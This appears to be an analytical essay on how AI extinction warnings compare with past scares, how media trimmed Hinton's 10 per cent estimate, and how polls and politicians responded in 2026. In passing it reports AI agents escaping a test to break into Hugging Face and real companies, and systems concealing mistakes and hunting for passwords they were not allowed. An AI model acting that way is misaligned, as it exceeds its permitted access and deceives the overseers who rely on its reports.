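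Samuel replied in print the same year. He said that a machine is not a genie, has no will of its own and, apart from occasional malfunctions, only carries out its programmer's intentions. Hochreiter makes a similar objection today. Neither Wiener nor Samuel could settle the matter with the computers of 1960. AI agents have since pursued goals by means that nobody intended, which supports Wiener on that point, although his larger fear remains untested. Wiener set no date, so his warning has lasted better than Ehrlich's but is also much harder to prove wrong.

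### How many alarms turn out to be false

All of these cases are famous, so we can't judge from them how often warnings are mistaken. The one systematic count is in "The precautionary principle and false alarms", Hansen and Tickner's chapter of the European Environment Agency report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They searched publications and interviewed experts to find cases where someone claimed that governments had regulated something harmless. They found 88 and checked each against scientific reviews, starting with those from international bodies. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists now had at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

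| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

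The other three false alarms were the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Swine flu is the most instructive. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an American base and killed one of them. It resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and it fitted three theories about when epidemics return. The experts who met President Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. A member of an earlier advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the committee never properly discussed this. The flu never came back, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over a rare nerve disease. The disease struck roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million other people.

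Hansen and Tickner count four false alarms among 88 cases, or under 5 per cent, and conclude that people worry too much about false alarms. But they were asking how often governments regulate harmless things, so their definition excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine, which frightened many parents into refusing a safe injection. A measure of how often warnings are wrong should include it. If all 11 unregulated alarms were mistaken, 15 of the 43 cases in the "real", "unregulated" and "false alarm" groups would be false, or 35 per cent. That is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The 32 uncertain cases could move the figure a long way in either direction.

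In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized the same team's earlier article on the 88 cases. He argued that its criteria can classify a risk as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as facts. In an opinion piece published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance called the confidence threshold subjective and the whole report political. It also said the list treated the MMR question as undecided, which is wrong.

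The selection of cases is a more basic problem. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that most came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. Those critics had counted second-hand smoke and global warming as false alarms, so the small number of real false alarms partly reflects a poor list. The list also leaves out warnings that everybody accepted and scares that everybody forgot. Nearly all the cases concern health or the environment, with harms far short of extinction. The count is good evidence that people often call a warning false when it isn't, but nobody can use it to estimate how likely Hinton's warning is to be false.

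### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A warning that prevents a disaster can look like a false alarm, because in both cases no disaster happens. Suppose governments act on 100 warnings, of which 50 are correct, and prevent 40 of the 50 disasters, leaving 10 to occur. Someone who counts the other 90 warnings as false alarms will conclude that the experts were wrong 90 per cent of the time, when they were wrong only half the time.

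The people who benefit are also impossible to identify. CHE (2013), a set of slides on the European report, cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Nobody knows who would have had those cancers, but the companies that had to change their products were easy to find.

Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked, so that claim needs evidence of how the response prevented the harm. The evidence is strong for ozone. The ozone layer was already thinning, chlorine in the stratosphere fell after the Montreal Protocol, and the damage stopped getting worse. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. That figure depends on their model, but the same chemistry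 explains changes that scientists have measured.

Vaccination can't explain why there was no swine flu epidemic in 1976, because only a fifth of Americans were vaccinated and the disease did not appear in other countries. Safety rules don't explain why recombinant DNA has proved harmless, because it remained so after scientists relaxed them. Ehrlich deserves little credit for the better harvests, since Borlaug's seeds had reached India before Ehrlich's book came out. There is no comparable test for nuclear war. Fear of it may have made leaders more careful, as the signers of the manifesto hoped, or the danger may always have been smaller than the signers thought.

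### How far AI resembles these cases

Rowland and Molina could support their warning about ozone with a reaction that any well-equipped chemist could repeat. AI researchers can test parts of their argument in a similar way, as Hubinger's group did by training models to misbehave, but they can't test the part about systems much smarter than people. In this respect the AI warning is less secure than the one about ozone, and somewhat less secure than the one about nuclear winter, whose researchers can at least study real smoke.

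The ozone warning also had a clear early sign. The British station in Antarctica had measured ozone in the same way since 1957, so the one-third drop it recorded was hard to dispute. Break-ins by AI agents are early signs of a kind, but there is no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping human control. AI companies own most of the data, and testing a model can change how it behaves, whereas measuring ozone doesn't alter it.

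The biggest difference from Asilomar is who could stop the work. Berg and his colleagues ran the laboratories involved, few others could do the experiments, and no company yet sold anything made with the technique. Physicists had found restraint much harder. Time's *Doomsday* calls a 1939 appeal the last comparable attempt at self-policing. A few physicists had asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Rotblat left the bomb project five years later, and his departure did not slow it.

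Like Rotblat, Hinton and Bengio cannot stop the work by withdrawing from it, because the AI companies can continue without them. The heads of those companies do control the work, and several signed the 2023 statement on extinction but continued it. To stop, each would have to trust competitors at home and abroad to stop too, for as long as it took to make the technology safe, whereas Berg's group needed its colleagues to wait only seven months.

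## How warnings reach the public and lawmakers, and what they change

Hinton and Bengio can't stop AI development themselves, so their warnings can reduce the risk only by changing what companies, voters and governments do. Most people see only a headline or a short clip, not the full argument, and an editor decides how much of the warning to include.

### How a television answer became a headline

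On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on Newsnight whether the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade was greater than 10 per cent. He first said that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. NDTV quotes him as saying that 10 per cent "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and immediately adding, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." Derbyshire repeated the number without that caveat, Hinton said "Yes", and she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

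Newsnight posted the clip on X with a quotation that starts at Derbyshire's repetition, so the quotation leaves out Hinton's doubt and the ten-year limit. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collects some of the replies. Several are about Derbyshire's shock, including one that says "it's getting real when the anchors are breaking character". The Poke is a humour site that picks out striking posts, so its selection is weak evidence of how viewers in general reacted.

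Other editors also put the number in the headline and left the doubt for the article. NDTV Profit's headline included "10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable", while "nobody knows how to estimate it" appeared in the article. The headline of 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) says that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity is not scaremongering, but the article's first sentence says that Hinton finds the probability very hard to estimate. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) dropped the number and asked whether AI could really kill humans within a decade. The question suggests some uncertainty, but readers can't tell from it that Hinton himself is uncertain.

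Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade when Derbyshire asked Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's prediction. 凤凰网 credits the figure to Coxon, whom it calls a top safety researcher, although he had moved to safety work only a week before he left. Hinton was partly reacting to Hubinger's estimate, but someone who read about one and then the other could easily have counted them as two separate judgements. Hinton had been saying 10 to 20 per cent for about two years, so he wasn't simply repeating Hubinger, but his answer added less new evidence than the headlines suggested.

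Hinton's full answer means that the risk is serious and nobody knows its size, but without his doubt, 10 per cent looks like a measurement. His suggestion about what to do received even less attention. NDTV quotes him as saying that people have to work out how to design AI "so that it won't want to" kill them, but only at the very end of its article.

### The dispute with Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang was then the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models. In a CBS interview due to air in full on 20 September, he said there was a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* and The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* both summarise this as a claim that AI poses no risk of human extinction. Journalists had shortened Hinton's claim in much the same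 way. Huang may well believe there is no such risk, but in the words they quote he was talking about 2030, the date in Coxon's warning. A person could agree with him about 2030 and with Hinton about the coming decades.

Later that month Huang criticised Hinton by name on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "All of his predictions have been wrong" and calling the 10 to 20 per cent figure "not grounded on science". According to Geo News (2026), he also said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", and questioned whether frightening the public served any purpose.

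Huang is right about Hinton's number, which Hinton described to NDTV Profit as more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. But Huang's estimate of zero has no better basis, and it is a much stronger claim because it rules out every possible route to disaster. His remark about Hinton's predictions is false, because although Hinton was wrong about radiologists, he was right about neural networks when most of his field was not.

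Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October with his comparison to a bus that has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He said he was not predicting anything specific. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes his explanation that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". This explains why he gives a number, but Huang had asked what it was based on. Bus passengers would take the 10 per cent seriously because they would assume that somebody had inspected the bus or counted earlier crashes. Hinton's number is more like an expression of unease from someone who helped to build the technology. Many people would take that unease seriously too, but they wouldn't need a percentage to do so.

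Hinton also said that Huang had a large financial interest in fast progress because he wanted to sell more chips. That is a good reason to check Huang's claims carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The two men agree more than the insults suggest. Huang told Klein that AI companies that lack control of their systems should not ship them, and he told CBS that nobody should ever deliver unsafe products. But this rule does not cover the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, which escaped during a test and had not been shipped. On the day of the *Guardian* interview, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published a letter addressing this gap. Constantin reports that the signers want an international organisation to decide how securely developers must confine models capable of hacking, and to record failures.

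Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, and Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) gives the date as 12 November. He left after a board inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and his departure was unrelated to his argument with Hinton.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

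Huang thinks frightening the public is harmful. Gebru and Stilgoe object more specifically that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The journal *Nature* took the same position in a 2023 editorial, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price discusses the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He thinks that if a possible disaster is very large, the risk needs to clear only a low bar to deserve public discussion.

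Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose the analysis that gives the result they want. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

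In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction. The experiments had so many participants that the researchers would probably have noticed any large drop in concern about present harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a frightening story makes readers worry less about other things. But a parliamentary committee has limited time and a research funder has limited money, so attention to one risk can leave less for others even when people's worries don't compete in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI systems as human, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions'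 agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at that wider question and finds the distraction claim "largely unsupported", because attention to present problems has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because public interest in AI in general grew after ChatGPT, and attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

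### What an hour of argument did to one audience

People who attend a talk hear far more of the case than people who read a headline. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

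*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares surveys of attendees taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

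The change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

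The groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. The experts' row is almost useless as evidence on its own, because it reflects only two people who changed their minds. Even so, the overall pattern fits the 2023 debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which sceptics who already knew the arguments spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates.

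The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident, and treats this as a sign that they really had updated their beliefs. They probably had, but an hour with a skilled advocate can make people more confident whether or not the advocate is right. Kestin raised objections, but nobody gave a talk for the other side, and no second audience heard a sceptic such as LeCun.

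The paper reports most of the study's other weaknesses. People had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt expected to give a higher number afterwards. The survey ended with the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Soares had an interest in the result as the speaker and as an author of the book. The study shows that a talk can quickly shift the views of interested newcomers, but an ordinary audience might react quite differently.

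### Whether scientists lose trust by taking sides or admitting doubt

Scientists who warn the public may worry that people will stop trusting them. The two best-known experiments on this were not about AI.

John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment in *Environmental Communication* in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults one of six versions of a social-media post by an invented climate scientist and asked how credible he was. The versions ranged from reporting a finding to supporting a particular policy. His credibility was about equally high in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the versions.

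Which policy a scientist supports seems to matter, not just whether he supports one. But the experiment had only about 206 people per version, so by a standard calculation it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least a quarter as large as the usual spread in people's ratings.

Hinton's call for an independent authority to approve new models resembles the policies Kotcher's group tested, but his description of President Trump as "a corrupt, senile felon" does not. He said this in the same *Guardian* interview as the bus comparison, and Common Dreams put the insult in its headline. It could make Trump's supporters trust Hinton less, an effect that a call for carbon limits did not have, though nobody has tested this with Hinton.

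In a 2020 paper in *PNAS*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, on how telling people that a figure is uncertain affects their trust in it. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement in words that it was uncertain. One of the experiments took place on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words.

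Editors therefore probably had little reason to fear that Hinton's doubt would put readers off. His range of 10 to 20 per cent is like the numerical version, which did almost no damage. "Nobody knows how to estimate it" is closer to the version in words, but goes further than anything in those experiments. Statisticians know how to measure unemployment and can say roughly how far off they might be, whereas Hinton says that no reliable method exists. Readers who learn this might reasonably trust his number much less, because they would understand him better.

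### What Americans fear and what they put first

Polls in 2025 and 2026 found that most Americans were uneasy about AI. The table draws on The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, a May 2026 CBS News poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and a post-election article by NDTV. Quotations use the wording in these reports.

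| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies should get AI right "even if it means slower progress" | 77% |
| CBS/YouGov, May 2026, 2,064 adults | Government policy "certainly or probably will not" make sure AI is used appropriately | Two-thirds |
| CBS/YouGov, September 2026, 2,051 adults | They worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most |
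| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | It is "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control | About 80% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | Technology companies have not done enough to prevent harm to society | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | AI is a threat to American workers | 84% |

None of these questions mentions extinction. People who want AI "under human control" may be thinking of a superintelligence, a driverless lorry or software that rejects insurance claims. Pollsters have also used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which does mention extinction. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But it is easy to agree that something should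 be "a" priority without having to rank it against others.

The AP-NORC poll has the same problem. About 80 per cent of people gave a high rating to keeping AI under human control, and about 80 per cent did the same for protecting workers, so at least about 60 per cent must have rated both highly. The poll can't show which of the two they would choose if the government could do only one. Most people also gave high ratings to protecting the environment and growing the economy.

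Other answers suggest that the public would not rank extinction as its top worry. In its September poll, CBS News found that even more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. The *Los Angeles Times* article quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, whose "No. 1 concern" is losing his job to a self-driving truck. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate people, and said he could do nothing to control how AI evolved. He is only one person, but AI researchers show a similar pattern. Half of them put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but very few name it as their main worry.

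Politicians lose votes over the issues people put first. A candidate can agree with 80 per cent of voters that AI should stay under human control, yet do nothing about it without losing their votes, as long as those voters decide on the basis of jobs or prices.

### How companies, the president and Congress responded

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes AI models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. According to Mediafax, Amodei proposed three steps and promised that Anthropic would take the first whatever its competitors did.

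In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Hinton says that AI companies claim to want regulation but usually oppose any particular rule. The same article quotes a sceptic, the investor Michael Burry, who thinks the talk of danger may be an excuse for slower progress or a way to raise the companies' value before they sell shares to the public. These are guesses about motives, and the companies can best answer them by accepting a specific rule that costs them money.

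President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and says China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Hinton thinks there has been little political resistance to this position because Huang "has Trump's ear" and many companies are afraid of offending the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

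Members of Congress also received a briefing in September, but this does not commit them to vote for anything. Any new federal law would need either the signature of a president who opposes regulation or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The Democrats won the midterm elections in November. NDTV reports that on the Thursday after the vote, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 4.4 per cent and Nvidia fell by 9.3 per cent. It says investors feared more scrutiny of AI and its data centres. Since the whole market fell, only about half of Nvidia's loss was specific to Nvidia or similar companies.

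When AI came up in the campaign, it was often because of data centres, which affect local electricity bills, so the result doesn't show what voters think about the risk of extinction. The AP-NORC poll, published less than a month earlier, found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans say that AI is developing too fast.

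The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so nobody yet knows what it will do. Ritesh Malik, an investor who spoke to NDTV, expects no sweeping AI law before 2029, while Trump is in office. He expects Congress to question the heads of AI companies, examine data centre construction and fight over whether the federal government can override state AI laws. Praveen Agrawal of the bank OakNorth thinks limits on data centres would have little effect until after 2028, because companies are already building the capacity they need until then.

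### Separating the effects of warnings from the effects of incidents

This political activity may have been a response to AI incidents as well as to the warnings from Hinton, Coxon and the others who spoke out. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and more incidents came to light while the warnings were in the news. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected behaviour, including systems that concealed mistakes and looked for passwords they weren't supposed to have. Google admitted that its Gemini agents had entered the systems of three real companies during a test.

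Some responses are easier to trace to a cause than others. Coxon's resignation clearly led to the Newsnight interview and to Huang's remark about 2030, since both were replies to what Anthropic's researchers had said. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted the Senate inquiry. The October letter from about 400 scientists is a warning, but the summer's incidents directly prompted its demand for containment standards and a record of failures.

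It is less clear whether Coxon's resignation prompted Amodei's essay. Many reports connect the two because the essay appeared only four days later. But the reason Amodei gives is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, because AI systems now help to build their successors. He had probably started writing before Coxon resigned, since four days is a short time to write a three-step plan for an industry. The resignation may have affected when he published the essay and how many people read it.

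Some of the caution is older than both the incidents and the September warnings. In 2025, the Axios Harris poll found that a large majority wanted slower, more careful development. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of data centres until Congress passes protections against the dangers of AI. The bill has not become law. Earlier warnings may have contributed to this caution, but so may lost jobs, electricity prices and people's own experience with chatbots.

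A pollster could have measured the two effects separately by asking the same question before the July attack, in August, and after Coxon resigned. The CBS polls of May and September don't allow this comparison because their main questions were different.

Warnings and incidents also make each other more effective. Hinton had talked since 2023 about systems that create their own subgoals, so when the agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, journalists had an explanation ready and an expert to call. The attack also made his warning harder to dismiss as science fiction. Similarly, the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on a theory and some laboratory chemistry, but governments agreed on international cuts only after scientists found damage to the ozone layer over Antarctica.
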